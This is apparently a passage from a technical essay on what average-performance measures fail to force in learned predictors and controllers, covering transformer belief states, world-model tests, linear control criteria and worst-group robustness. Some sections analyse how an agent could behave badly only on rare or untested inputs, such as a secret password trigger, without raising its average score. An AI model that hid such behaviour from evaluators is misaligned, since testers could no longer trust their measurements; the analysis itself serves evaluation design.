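A window predictor is also hard to learn. With only two symbols, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible windows of length 1,000, so counting what followed each one would need an impossible amount of data. On a plausible assumption about computational hardness, Sharan and colleagues show that no efficient algorithm can do fundamentally better on some hidden Markov models. But many real sources are easier than these, and a trained network may track their hidden state because this is easier to learn than a vast table of windows. In that case, the structure would come from the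 learning process rather than being forced by the bound on the gap.

Sharan and colleagues think their theorem is encouraging for financial forecasting, where the goal is average accuracy. For language, they take it as a warning that average error is a poor metric for training and evaluating models, because the main message of a narrative doesn't appear in any single short segment. They suggest scoring predictors only at selected moments, or giving more weight to uncommon words, but caution that their proof might extend to such reweighted scores. In the password example, a score restricted to the symbols after each marker would immediately reveal the forgetful predictor's errors, but only a tester who knew about the password would choose that score.

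### Which distinctions go first

Many memories fall between one that allows perfect prediction and a fixed short window. *Structure or Noise?* (2007) studies them with rate–distortion theory, which gives the shortest description possible for a given loss of fidelity. Here the description is the memory, its length is the information it retains about the past, and the loss is the information about the future that the past contains but the memory lacks. The causal states have zero loss, and a predictor that tolerates more loss can use a simpler memory. If only the next observation counts, the loss equals the log-loss gap of the best predictor that uses the memory.

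We can see which distinctions a memory should give up first by comparing what each merger adds to the gap with how much memory it saves. Suppose two histories give an event probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the second history becomes rarer:

| Share of the second history | Added to the gap by merging (bits) | Memory saved (bits) | Gap per bit saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.53 | 1 | 0.53 |
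| 1 in 100 | 0.025 | 0.081 | 0.31 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0025 | 0.011 | 0.22 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0000025 | 0.000021 | 0.12 |

The difference between the two forecasts is the same in every row, but the value in the last column falls as the second history becomes rarer. A predictor with limited memory should therefore drop the rare distinctions first. The value falls slowly because a rare distinction also takes up little memory on average. If the two histories led to completely different outcomes, the last column would be 1 in every row.

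Among equally rare distinctions, a predictor first drops those between the most similar forecasts. The exact solution is more flexible than this table because it can also assign a history to one of several memory states at random. *Circumventing the Curse of Dimensionality in Prediction* shows how to calculate the whole trade-off from the causal states. More direct methods use longer and longer histories, and the number of possible histories quickly becomes unmanageable.

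### Belief states inside transformers

Trained networks predict somewhat short of optimally, so the theory doesn't determine how much of the belief state they keep. Shai and colleagues looked for the belief state in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer processes a sequence of symbols, called tokens, in layers. At each token, every layer reads from and adds to the same list of numbers, the residual stream.

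Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next token of Mess3, a source with three hidden states and three tokens. The possible belief states of this source form a fractal within a triangle. They then fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream to the correct belief state. The map reproduced the fractal, including on the 80% of the data they had held out. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the fitted map sent everything to the centre of the triangle. The fractal appeared gradually during training, and the map's error fell as the network's log loss approached the optimum.

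Their other source emits two random bits, followed by a bit that is 1 if exactly one of those two was 1. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next bit. Distances between the network's internal representations closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched distances between next-bit forecasts much less well (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore kept distinctions that matter only for later forecasts, as in the 0, 1, R pattern. Shai and colleagues could recover the geometry of the belief states only by combining all the layers.

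Optimal prediction doesn't force the linear arrangement. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts the second source perfectly but doesn't represent its belief states linearly. They also left open how near-optimality affects the representation, and whether the network uses that representation to update its beliefs. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) addresses part of this, arguing that attention, which combines information from different positions in the sequence, modifies the ideal updates.

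Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested six open language models that had not been trained on such sources. They gave each model sequences of 20,000 tokens from 40 hidden Markov models, then fitted linear maps to predict the belief states from the activations over the last 5,000 tokens. At the best layer for each source and model, these maps had an R² between 0.83 and 0.99. They also replaced the part of the activations that encoded the belief state with the encoding of a different belief. The models' forecasts shifted towards those that the new belief implied, while inserting a random belief did not have this effect.

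Yet the models' forecasts were no better than a fairly short window would allow. On four representative sources, Qwen3.5-9B was about as accurate as an ideal predictor that sees only the last 4 to 11 tokens. From the log-loss gap alone, a tester could not have ruled out that the model used only such a window. The internal evidence shows more structure than that gap requires, and the activations often contained enough information for better forecasts than the models gave.

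Balcells and colleagues chose sources that language models can predict well, so we can't assume the same results for every source. For Mess3, the belief state and the next-token forecast are linearly equivalent, so we can't use a linear map to tell which of them the model represents. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) argues that evidence from artificial token sequences doesn't show that models keep belief states when they process ordinary language. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to search for belief states without knowing them in advance. In a small test network, the method recovered all five hidden components with a mean R² of 0.61. It could help with ordinary language, where nobody can calculate the true belief states.

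### Good directions from a bad map

Other experiments seem to show the opposite. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. One model was trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and a third on random walks. Each model's most likely next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time.

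Vafa and colleagues then took pairs of different routes that lead to the same intersection with the same destination. A model with an accurate map should accept the same continuations after both. The three models had precision scores of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.50, where 1 is perfect. When they replaced 1% of the first model's turns with random legal ones, the share of valid rides fell from 99% to 69%.

Their explanation resembles the contrast between a zero log-loss gap and a small one. They prove that a model which always identifies exactly the legal next tokens has fully recovered the rules of its world. But a model that is nearly always right may have recovered almost nothing. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000, until every column is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of one in seven uses no information about the board, yet its next move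 is legal in more than 99% of board positions. Two different boards may allow the same moves for hundreds of turns before a move is legal on one and not the other.

Move legality and log loss measure different things, and a failed test of continuations doesn't show where the model went wrong. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map in the internal activity of the random-walk model. They could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. When they changed the encoded position of the taxi to another intersection, the model usually chose the right turn from there. The model still made an illegal move on 8.5% of rides between randomly chosen points.

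The main problem was that the model sometimes lost track of its position. It represents thousands of intersections in a small part of its residual stream, so their representations overlap. Errors became more likely when the model had already made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such positions made up only 0.1% of ordinary data, compared with 5.4% of the test. Even an extra bit of log loss at every such position would add only 0.001 bits to the model's average log-loss gap. Strengthening the correct position signal raised the share of legal rides from 91.5% to 97.3%.

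Many of the model's confusions also added little to its log loss. It tended to give similar representations to intersections with the same legal moves, so when it mistook one for another, it often still predicted a legal turn. We would expect this, because merging two histories adds little log loss when they call for similar forecasts.

So a model can have an accurate internal map and still behave incoherently. But the models trained on shortest routes did have poor maps. By the same test, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections in them, even though their next turns were also nearly always legal. Models with high average accuracy could therefore have either a good map or a poor one, seemingly depending on their training data. A random walk visits many situations that a shortest route avoids, so a model's failure to learn them increases its training loss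 more.

### Orbits without Newton

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked instead what a good predictor learns when given a new task. They trained a transformer on 10 million sequences of simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. The predicted forces didn't follow Newton's law, and the formulas that best fit them differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

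A small log-loss gap doesn't rule this out. Gravity accelerates light and heavy planets equally, so a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit when the sun is much heavier. But the force on the planet is proportional to its mass. Even a perfect predictor of these orbits would therefore have little need to represent the planet's mass, which the new task depends on. This can't explain the whole failure, since the predicted forces also failed to follow any consistent law, but it shows that the laws behind the data can include more than is needed to predict the data.

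The same work found a similar pattern in Othello. A model further trained to reconstruct the board from the moves so far often got the board wrong but still identified the right set of legal next moves. All the types of network tested treated positions with the same legal moves more similarly than positions with different ones. Differences between positions with the same legal moves will matter later in the game, but a transformer can reread all the moves before each prediction, so it doesn't have to carry every distinction forward.

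One possible remedy is to change what the network must predict. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) proposes training a transformer to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. Beckmann and colleagues compared two small random-walk models and found that this extra objective raised the share of recoverable streets from 81.9% to 94.8%. With forced detours, the share of rides completed barely changed, from 77.5% to 78.5%.

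Different models of the same system can give correct predictions. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that transformers which see a long stretch of an orbit learn a model like Kepler's, based on the geometry of the whole curve, while those that see only a short stretch learn one like Newton's, based on local forces. Both can predict where the planet will go next, so we can't tell from a small log-loss gap alone which model a network has learned.

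## Linear control: one system, four criteria, four controllers

For linear systems with quadratic costs, we can calculate the best controller exactly. This lets us keep the system fixed, change only the measure of performance, and see how the controller changes.

Control theorists call the system to be controlled the plant. Its state x is a list of n numbers, such as a helicopter's angles and speeds. At each step the controller chooses an input u, then an unknown disturbance w arrives, and the state becomes

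x′ = Ax + Bu + w,

where the matrices A and B describe the plant. Each step costs a weighted sum of squares of the state and the input, so the controller has to keep x near zero without using large inputs. In the simplest example, x, u and w are single numbers, x′ = x + u + w, and each step costs x² + u².

*Optimal Competitive-Ratio Control* (Sabag, Lale and Hassibi, 2022) compares the four criteria. Two of them measure the controller against a clairvoyant one that knows all future disturbances. The energy of a disturbance is the sum of its squares over all steps.

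- Expected cost is the average cost per step when the disturbances are random. The controller that minimises it is called LQG (linear-quadratic-Gaussian) or H2.
- Worst-case cost is the largest total cost per unit of disturbance energy. H-infinity control minimises it.
- Worst-case regret is the largest excess over the clairvoyant's cost, again per unit of energy. Regret-optimal control minimises it.
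- The competitive ratio is the largest ratio of the controller's cost to the clairvoyant's. Because these are costs, the ratio is at least 1 and lower is better. Competitive control minimises it.

Regret and the competitive ratio use the same benchmark here, unlike in the online problems described earlier. Their controllers differ only because regret subtracts the clairvoyant's cost and the competitive ratio divides by it.

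### The scalar example

The first case uses expected cost as the criterion and assumes the controller can see x. The part of the future cost that depends on the current state is Px², for some constant P. The controller chooses u to minimise u² + P(x + u)², which gives u = −Kx with K = P/(1 + P), and the minimum is Px²/(1 + P). Adding the current step's x² gives P = 1 + P/(1 + P), or P² = P + 1, so P is 1.618 and the gain K is 0.618. The variance of the disturbance raises the cost but doesn't affect the gain.

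For worst-case cost, we require the total cost to stay below γ² times the disturbance energy, for a chosen level γ. This is a game against an adversary who is penalised γ²w² for each disturbance w. With γ = 2, the adversary chooses w to maximise P(x + u + w)² − 4w², and the maximum is M(x + u)² with M = 4P/(4 − P). The controller then minimises u² + M(x + u)², so its gain is M/(1 + M), and P = 1 + M/(1 + M). These equations reduce to P² − P = 4/3, so P is 1.758 and the gain is P − 1 = 0.758. The controller corrects more strongly because the adversary's best reply is w = 0.19x, which pushes the state further from zero.

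(The formula that Goel and Hassibi (2021), in *Competitive Control*, print for this case would give 0.637. That is the right gain for a controller that sees w before it acts, but not for one that must act first.)

The LQG controller already meets a level of 2, which requires a worst-case cost of at most 2² = 4 per unit of disturbance energy. Under a constant disturbance w, a controller with gain k lets x settle at w/k and applies u = −w, so its cost per unit of energy is 1 + 1/k². For gains up to 1, this is the worst case. It equals 3.618 for the LQG gain, and any gain between about 0.58 and 1.21 meets the level. The lowest achievable worst-case cost is 2, at a gain of 1. As γ grows, the gain from the game falls back to the LQG gain of 0.618.

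The formulas in *Regret-Optimal LQR Control* (Sabag, Lale and colleagues, 2021) give u = −0.618x − 0.276w₋ for worst-case regret, where w₋ is the previous disturbance. The 2022 paper proves that the LQG controller is optimal for the competitive ratio whenever the state, input and disturbance are single numbers. In this example, its cost is 3.618 times the clairvoyant controller's when the disturbance is a regular oscillation of any frequency. The scalar plant therefore has three different controllers, and a fourth appears only in larger plants.

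| Controller | Expected cost | Worst-case cost | Worst-case regret | Competitive ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LQG and competitive: u = −0.618x | 1.62 | 3.62 | 2.62 | 3.62 |
| H-infinity: u = −x | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 10.0 |
| Regret-optimal: u = −0.618x − 0.276w₋ | 1.82 | 2.37 | 1.37 | 7.85 |

The expected costs assume independent disturbances of variance 1. The H-infinity controller's ratio of 10 occurs when the disturbance changes sign at every step. The clairvoyant controller's cost is then only 0.2 per unit of disturbance energy, while the H-infinity controller's is 2, as it is at every frequency. The H-infinity criterion does not reward a lower cost on easy disturbances.

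### Memory in place of foresight

When the state is visible, the LQG and H-infinity controllers need no memory. The regret-optimal controller has to remember the last disturbance, or enough to calculate it. In the scalar example, the clairvoyant's rule shows why:

u = −0.618(x + w₀ + 0.382w₁ + 0.146w₂ + …),

where w₀ is the disturbance about to arrive, w₁ is the next one, and so on. *Regret-optimal control in dynamic environments* finds the same pattern in general: that 2020 paper shows that the clairvoyant's input is the LQG input plus a weighted sum of future disturbances.

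An LQG controller leaves out the future terms because they average to zero. The regret-optimal controller replaces them with the approximation, based on past disturbances, that minimizes the largest error. Finding this approximation is known as the Nehari problem. The last disturbance is an excellent predictor of the next when the disturbance is constant, but it has no predictive value when disturbances are independent, and reacting to it then raises the expected cost by 12%.

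In a plant with n state variables, the approximation takes n extra numbers. Sabag and colleagues tested the resulting controller on a model of a Boeing 747 in level flight. It did slightly worse than LQG under purely random disturbances but beat both LQG and H-infinity when the disturbances included a small constant push. When the researchers doubled the power of the push, H-infinity did best.

The competitive controller in the 2022 paper adds 2n numbers to the LQG rule. The ratio requires it to do well on disturbances for which the clairvoyant's cost is low, so it first rescales the disturbance so that its energy equals that cost. The rescaling uses n numbers, and approximating the future terms uses another n. Goel and Hassibi use the same rescaling to turn the competitive problem into an H-infinity problem for an artificial plant with 2n state variables.

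These counts describe the published formulas, and a particular plant may need less. In the scalar case, the two extra numbers cancel out entirely.

### Estimates that depend on the cost

Now suppose the controller receives only a noisy measurement y = x + v of the state x. To minimize expected cost, it should estimate x and then act as if the estimate were correct.

In the scalar example, the expected cost is an amount that the controller can't change plus the expected value of 2.618(u + 0.618x)² at each step. The second term is smallest at u = −0.618x̂, where x̂ is the mean of x given the measurements so far. Its minimum is proportional to the variance of the estimation error, x − x̂. The controller can't affect that variance, because x̂ accounts for its inputs and they shift x and x̂ equally.

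This result is called the separation principle. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) proves it for the general linear-Gaussian case, where the control gain depends on the plant and the cost function, and the estimator depends on the plant, the sensors and the noise. If the cost function penalized inputs ten times as heavily, the controller would act more gently, but the estimator would stay the same.

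*The modularity of action and perception revisited* (2018) relates the separation principle to the idea that perception and action are separate modules. Even under LQG, the two are not fully separate, because the estimator needs a copy of each control input. *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (2011) extends the principle beyond Gaussian noise.

Under worst-case cost, the estimator also depends on the cost. *State-space solution to a minimum-entropy H-infinity-optimal control problem* (2014) describes the standard H-infinity estimator, which updates its estimate as if the worst disturbance were occurring. In the scalar game, that disturbance was 0.19x, and the coefficient 0.19 came from the cost.

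The cost also determines which estimation errors matter. Suppose an estimator corrects its estimate by g(y − x̂) at each step, and the disturbance and measurement noise have equal variance. The LQG estimator (the Kalman filter) uses g = 0.618, whatever weight we put on its errors. If we instead require the weighted squared error to stay below four times the combined energy of w and v, the game calculation gives g = 0.758 for a weight of 1 and 0.680 for a weight of ½.

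With a single state variable, this dependence on the weight disappears if we always seek the lowest achievable bound, because changing the weight only rescales every error. With several variables, the relative weights can still matter. The mean x̂ minimises the expected squared error of every variable at once, but an adversary targets whichever combination of errors is penalised most. In *A Robust Fault Detection Filter for Linear Time-Varying System with Non-Gaussian Noise* (2025), the designer therefore chooses which combinations of variables an H-infinity filter should estimate.

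Decoding an LQG controller's internal state would give us a best estimate of the plant's state that we could reuse for another goal. An H-infinity controller's internal state would mix information about the plant with the controller's objective.

Using expected cost alone doesn't guarantee separation, though. *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations* (2025) keeps the expected quadratic cost but lets the input affect how the sensors respond to the state. The controller's actions then change the estimation error, so it can be worth choosing an input partly to get a better measurement.

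Even within linear control, "low regret" has several meanings, because the benchmark can differ. *Regret-Optimal Control under Partial Observability* (Hajar, Sabag and Hassibi, 2023) points out that when the state is hidden and the clairvoyant must also rely on noisy measurements, no single clairvoyant is best for every sequence of disturbances and sensor errors. The designer has to choose one as the benchmark, and the paper uses the one with the lowest expected cost. *Regret-optimal measurement-feedback control* (2020) makes the same choice but notes that a worst-case benchmark would also be natural. In *Robust Regret Control with Uncertainty-Dependent Baseline* (2025), the plant is uncertain, and the benchmark is a controller designed with exact knowledge of the plant.

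The memory also grows. An LQG controller needs an estimate of n numbers, while the main component of the controller that Hajar and colleagues derive has 6n internal variables. They don't claim that 6n is the minimum.

### Four controllers for a helicopter

Sabag and colleagues compared all four controllers on a linear model of a hovering twin-engine helicopter, with eight state variables and four inputs. In this test, the controllers had access to the whole state.

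| Controller | Expected cost | Worst-case cost | Worst-case regret | Competitive ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LQG | 32,400 | 1,950,000 | 1,620,000 | 679 |
| H-infinity | 670,000 | 659,000 | 659,000 | 2,670,000 |
| Regret-optimal | 501,000 | 834,000 | 494,000 | 1,960,000 |
| Competitive | 56,600 | 4,260,000 | 3,890,000 | 11.8 |

Each controller is best by its own criterion, and the differences are large. Under random noise, the H-infinity controller's cost is about 20 times that of LQG. The competitive controller's cost is less than twice that of LQG under the same noise, but its worst-case cost is more than six times that of H-infinity.

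They then simulated particular disturbances. Under random noise, LQG did best, with the competitive controller fairly close behind. Under a slow oscillation at the frequency that hurts the competitive controller most, H-infinity did best and the competitive controller did worst. At roughly twice that frequency, the regret-optimal controller did best, and under fast oscillations the competitive controller was well ahead.

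The competitive controller does badly on slow oscillations because even the clairvoyant controller incurs a high cost on them. A high cost there raises the ratio only a little, so the design can allow it in exchange for lower costs elsewhere. The competitive ratio is therefore the wrong criterion for a designer who cares about the absolute damage from a slow, persistent gust.

### When a nearly optimal controller can do without the structure

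All these controllers are exactly optimal, and a slightly suboptimal controller may have a quite different structure. In the scalar example, we can measure how much each structure improves performance by calculating the best performance without it.

Suppose w and v both have variance 1 in LQG with noisy measurements. The best controller maintains an estimate based on all past measurements and has an expected cost of 2.236 per step. The memoryless controller u = −0.41y has an expected cost of 2.261, which is 1.1% higher. If the typical measurement error is ten times as large, the best memoryless controller is still about 2% worse than the optimum. A criterion that allows a cost 3% above the optimum therefore doesn't require the controller to estimate the state from past measurements in either case, although exact optimality does.

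The regret-optimal controller's extra memory helps somewhat more. When the state is visible, the rule of the form u = −kx with the lowest worst-case regret has a gain of about 0.875. Its regret is 1.48, compared with 1.37 for the regret-optimal controller. To keep worst-case regret below 1.48, a linear controller must use something beyond the current state, but it can come within 10% of the optimum without doing so.

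The gap between the two controllers' competitive ratios depends heavily on the plant. On the Boeing 747 model, Goel and Hassibi found a ratio of 1.77 for the competitive controller and 2.8 for LQG, so LQG would meet any standard looser than 2.8. For the helicopter, LQG's ratio is 679, so it fails even a standard as loose as 100. But LQG's failure doesn't prove that the competitive controller's 16 extra variables are necessary, because some other memoryless rule might meet the standard.

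## What an average leaves free: rare states, tail goals and untested inputs

In linear control, we could find out how much each structure helped by calculating the best performance without it. Even without such a calculation, we know that in any system, a bound on average regret can't force an agent to have a structure it needs only in sufficiently improbable situations. The size of the bound determines how improbable those situations must be.

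### Replacing the behaviour on a rare set

Let μ be the evaluation distribution over tasks, and let π be a competent agent with average regret ε₀. Choose any set B of tasks with total probability b. Now construct a second agent, π′, that acts exactly like π on every task outside B and does anything at all on the tasks in B. If R_max is the largest possible regret on a single task, then

average regret of π′ ≤ ε₀ + bR_max.

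The tasks outside B contribute at most ε₀, because π′ does as well on them as π and regret is never negative. Each task in B has regret at most R_max, and their total probability is b, so together they contribute at most b·R_max. When V is a probability of success, R_max is at most 1 for both plain and normalised regret.

A necessity theorem applies to every agent that meets its premise. If the premise allows an average regret of ε₀ + bR_max or more, both π and π′ meet it, so the theorem's conclusion must be true of both. The theorem therefore can't require a structure that only the tasks in B need, because π′ can do without it. For example, if π has an average regret of 0.002 and the premise allows 0.01, b can be as large as 0.008.

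The bound limits the total probability of the tasks an agent neglects, but not which tasks they are. In the faulty-machine example, forgetting the warning light added 0.0008 to the average regret. An otherwise perfect agent could ignore a dozen unrelated faults of the same frequency and still have an average regret below 0.01.

The argument covers only structures that rare situations need and common tasks don't. Suppose the warning light also showed which of two tools to use on ordinary jobs. An agent that forgot the light would then do worse on those jobs, so the agent would have to remember the light to keep its average loss low. That memory would also give it the information it needed when a fault occurred.

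The argument also proves only that π′ exists, not that training would produce it. An agent that behaves normally except on B may need extra structure to recognise B. An agent that just lacks something only B requires is usually simpler.

Log loss needs a slightly different argument because a single forecast can have infinite loss. Suppose there are K possible outcomes and the predictor gives each a probability of 1/K whenever it is in B. Its divergence from the truth is then at most log₂ K bits, so the log-loss gap rises by at most b log₂ K. With 50,000 possible outcomes and b = 0.0001, the increase is at most 0.0016 bits.

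### When actions determine which states arise

So far, the agent's behaviour has not affected which tasks come up. In a task with many steps, however, its actions affect which states it reaches, so we need to be careful about what b means.

Suppose π and π′ act alike except in a set of states B. Given the same starting state and the same random events, they do the same things until they first enter B. They therefore enter B in the same proportion of episodes, β. Their total rewards can differ only in those episodes, so π′ loses at most β times the largest possible difference in total reward.

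The relevant probability is thus the chance of ever entering B during an episode, which can be much larger than the share of time that π spends there. Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the agent has a one in 100,000 chance of slipping into B at each step. If π always leaves at once, it spends about one step in 100,000 in B, but it enters B in about 1% of episodes. An agent that stays in B until the end of the episode would spend about 0.5% of its time there, 500 times as much as π. A tester who sampled states only from recordings of π would greatly underestimate how much the change reduces performance.

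The better an agent is at avoiding dangerous states, the less its average regret depends on how it would behave in them. If π never enters B, then β is zero, and no behaviour in B can add to its average regret. For example, if a controller always keeps a reactor cool, its record contains no evidence about what it would do if the reactor overheated.

Testers who have a simulator and know which states to try can avoid this by starting some episodes in B. The evaluation distribution then sets the probability of B, which no longer depends on how well the agent avoids it.

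### Goals that seldom come up

An agent normally receives its goal as an explicit input, so it can neglect one goal without changing its behaviour on any other. The replacement argument therefore applies directly to tail goals.

Suppose an evaluation draws from 10,000 goals with equal probability. An agent could fail completely on 100 of them, succeed as often as possible on the rest, and have an average normalised regret of 0.01. With plain regret, it could have the same average while failing completely on 2,000 goals, if even the best policy achieves each of those only 5% of the time.

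An agent may neglect a goal and still have the knowledge to achieve it. If the 100 neglected goals depend on the same transition probabilities as the other 9,900, the agent's choices on the 9,900 may still reveal those probabilities. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent has the knowledge a tail goal requires when that goal depends on something no common goal does, such as the effect of an emergency switch.

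### Inputs that the evaluation never contains

For off-distribution inputs, b is exactly zero, so even a perfect average does not constrain the agent on them. Nayebi acknowledges that no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

This limits one of Nayebi's results. Suppose two agents' average regret tends to zero on the same evaluation, and neither agent's memory makes any distinction beyond those that confident bets require. Nayebi proves that if the evaluation tests all of those distinctions, each memory state of one agent corresponds to exactly one memory state of the other. He connects this to the hypothesis that capable networks converge on a shared model of reality. But the correspondence holds only for histories that the evaluation can produce. On other histories, one agent could distinguish situations that the other treats as the same.

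### Bounds for a single task or a new distribution

A low average does say something about each task that has positive probability. Since no regret is negative, the regret on task x contributes at least μ(x)R(x) to the average. An average of at most ε therefore implies that

R(x) ≤ ε/μ(x).

The limit on a predictor's divergence after a rare history had the same form. We can't improve it without further assumptions, because an agent might have all its regret on task x.

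This bound guarantees low regret on a rare task only if the average regret is very low. For a task that comes up once in a million times, guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 requires an average below one in ten million. If the best policy never fails, regret is the failure rate, and a tester would need about 30 million trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the average was that low. Testing the rare task directly would take only about 30 trials without a failure to be equally confident that its regret was below 0.1.

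A similar bound applies when the agent moves to a new distribution ν. If ν gives no task more than C times its old probability, then

average regret under ν = Σ ν(x)R(x) ≤ C Σ μ(x)R(x) ≤ Cε.

Suppose we test the agent where one machine in 1,000 is faulty, then send it to a factory where one in 50 is. Faults become 20 times as likely, so the average regret could be up to 20 times the original bound. This factor, C, would be 1,000 if every machine in the new factory were faulty. If the factory had a fault that the evaluation never included, C would be infinite.

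C can also grow quickly with episode length. If each of 100 independent inputs can become up to 10% more likely, a particular sequence of them can become up to 1.1¹⁰⁰ (nearly 14,000) times as likely.

A tester who can list m kinds of situation can limit C by giving each kind a 1/m share of the evaluation. The average regret within each kind is then at most mε, however rare that kind is in ordinary use. With ten kinds, this bound is only ten times weaker than the bound on the overall average. But someone has to list the kinds, and the evaluation no longer measures how well the agent does in ordinary use. The bound for each kind is also still an average, so the agent can still do badly in rare cases within a kind.

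### A distribution that includes every task

It might seem better to use an evaluation distribution that leaves nothing out. Li and Vitanyi (1992), in *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity*, studied one that gives an input x the probability

m(x) = 2^(−K(x)),

where K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. (The programs must mark their own end, which keeps the total probability from exceeding 1.) Simple inputs get high probabilities, and complicated ones get low but positive probabilities.

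They proved that, under the universal distribution, any algorithm's average running time is of the same order as its worst-case running time. Quicksort, a common sorting method, takes about n log n steps on average for a randomly ordered list of n items, but its simplest versions take about n² steps if the list is already sorted. A sorted list has a short description, so the distribution gives it a lot of weight, which raises the average to the order of n².

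The general proof uses the fact that the universal distribution m gives every input at least 1/c times the probability that P gives it, for any distribution P that a program can approximate from below. The factor c is roughly 2 to the power of that program's length. Now let P put all the weight for inputs of length n on the first input that takes the algorithm longest. A program can find this input by trying every input of that length, so m must give it at least 1/c of that weight. The average is therefore at least 1/c times the worst case.

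For regret, the bound for a single task becomes

R(x) ≤ ε × 2^(K(x)).

The factor is 1,024 for a task with a 10-bit description, about a million for 20 bits, and more than 10³⁰ for 100 bits. Suppose an agent misbehaves only when it receives a particular random 128-bit password. An average under the universal distribution would give practically no protection, because almost every such password takes about 128 bits to describe.

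The equality between average and worst case doesn't help much with trained networks either. The factor c grows exponentially with the length of the program that finds the worst input, and that program has to include the algorithm itself. A sorting algorithm takes up a few lines, but a network may have billions of weights that nobody knows how to summarise. A program that finds the task on which such a network does worst would therefore be very long, even though the task can be described in a few English words.

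A tester also can't draw tasks from exactly this distribution, because no program can calculate K(x) for every x. But evaluations should still give tasks with short descriptions more weight than a uniform distribution does.

### Birds on the wrong background

Image classifiers with good average accuracy can still fail on rare groups. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. The network had to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most birds appeared on the background that matched their type. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land.

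They also used CelebA, where the network had to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and MultiNLI, where it had to judge whether one sentence in a pair followed from the other or contradicted it. In both, a misleading cue usually gave the right answer, because few of the blond celebrities were men and contradictory sentences often contained words such as "never".

With ordinary training, the CelebA network was 94.8% accurate on average but 41.1% on its worst group. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training images. Going from 41.1% to 100% accuracy on a group of that size would have raised the average by only half a percentage point.

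Sagawa and colleagues then trained networks to minimise the loss on whichever group currently had the highest loss. At first, this made no difference on CelebA, where accuracy on the worst group was again 41.1%. Both networks had memorised the training images and classified at least 99.9% of them correctly in every group, so they already met the worst-group standard on those images. A necessity theorem assumes low regret on each group's whole distribution, and a near-perfect score on a few memorised examples doesn't establish that.

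The new objective helped once they prevented the networks from memorising, by penalising large weights or stopping training early. They also compared it with reweighting, in which the network sees every group equally often. The table gives the accuracy of the best version of each method, in per cent:

| Data | Average, ordinary training | Average, reweighted | Average, worst-group training | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, reweighted | Worst group, worst-group training |
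|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0 | 95.1 | 93.5 | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 94.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 | 81.2 | 81.4 | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

Worst-group training improved the worst group by 11 to 41 percentage points and reduced the average by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Reweighting did nearly as well on the images but failed on MultiNLI, where the networks seemed to fit one rare group at the expense of others.

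Even with the right groups, a tester can't always turn a worst-case standard into an average one by choosing better weights. By the minimax theorem, some weighting should have the same optimal value as the worst-group objective if the agent can choose its policy at random, but Sagawa and colleagues trained a single network. In their example with two data points, the best single model has a worst loss of 0.6, but minimising any weighted average gives a model with a worst loss of 1.

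### Not forced, but present

A network that performs badly on a rare group may still have the structure it needs there. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every background matched the bird. On test images that included mismatched backgrounds, its accuracy on the worst group was 38.4%. When they replaced the test backgrounds with grey, that accuracy rose to 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. The first network had features that could distinguish the birds, but its final layer relied too much on the background.

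They then retrained only that final layer, using a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. On the standard datasets, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% for Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% for CelebA. The results are similar to those of worst-group training, although the features came from a network trained for average accuracy.

One explanation is that the network had already learned to recognise birds. It started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, where telling birds apart was part of the task. A good average score on ImageNet may well have required these features, even if a good average score on Waterbirds did not.

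Kirichenko and colleagues also tested networks without this earlier training. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half, and both halves predicted the label perfectly. The trained networks relied entirely on the digit, so their worst-group accuracy was 0% when the halves disagreed. When the bottom half showed another digit or an item of clothing, a simple classifier could still identify it from the network's internal activity, but it did much worse with cars and trucks. When the top digit predicted the label only 99% of the time, the classifier recovered nearly all the available information for all three kinds of picture.

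Training can therefore produce a structure that the performance standard doesn't require, but not reliably. The cars and trucks were harder to recognise than the other pictures, and the network had an easy alternative that worked every time.

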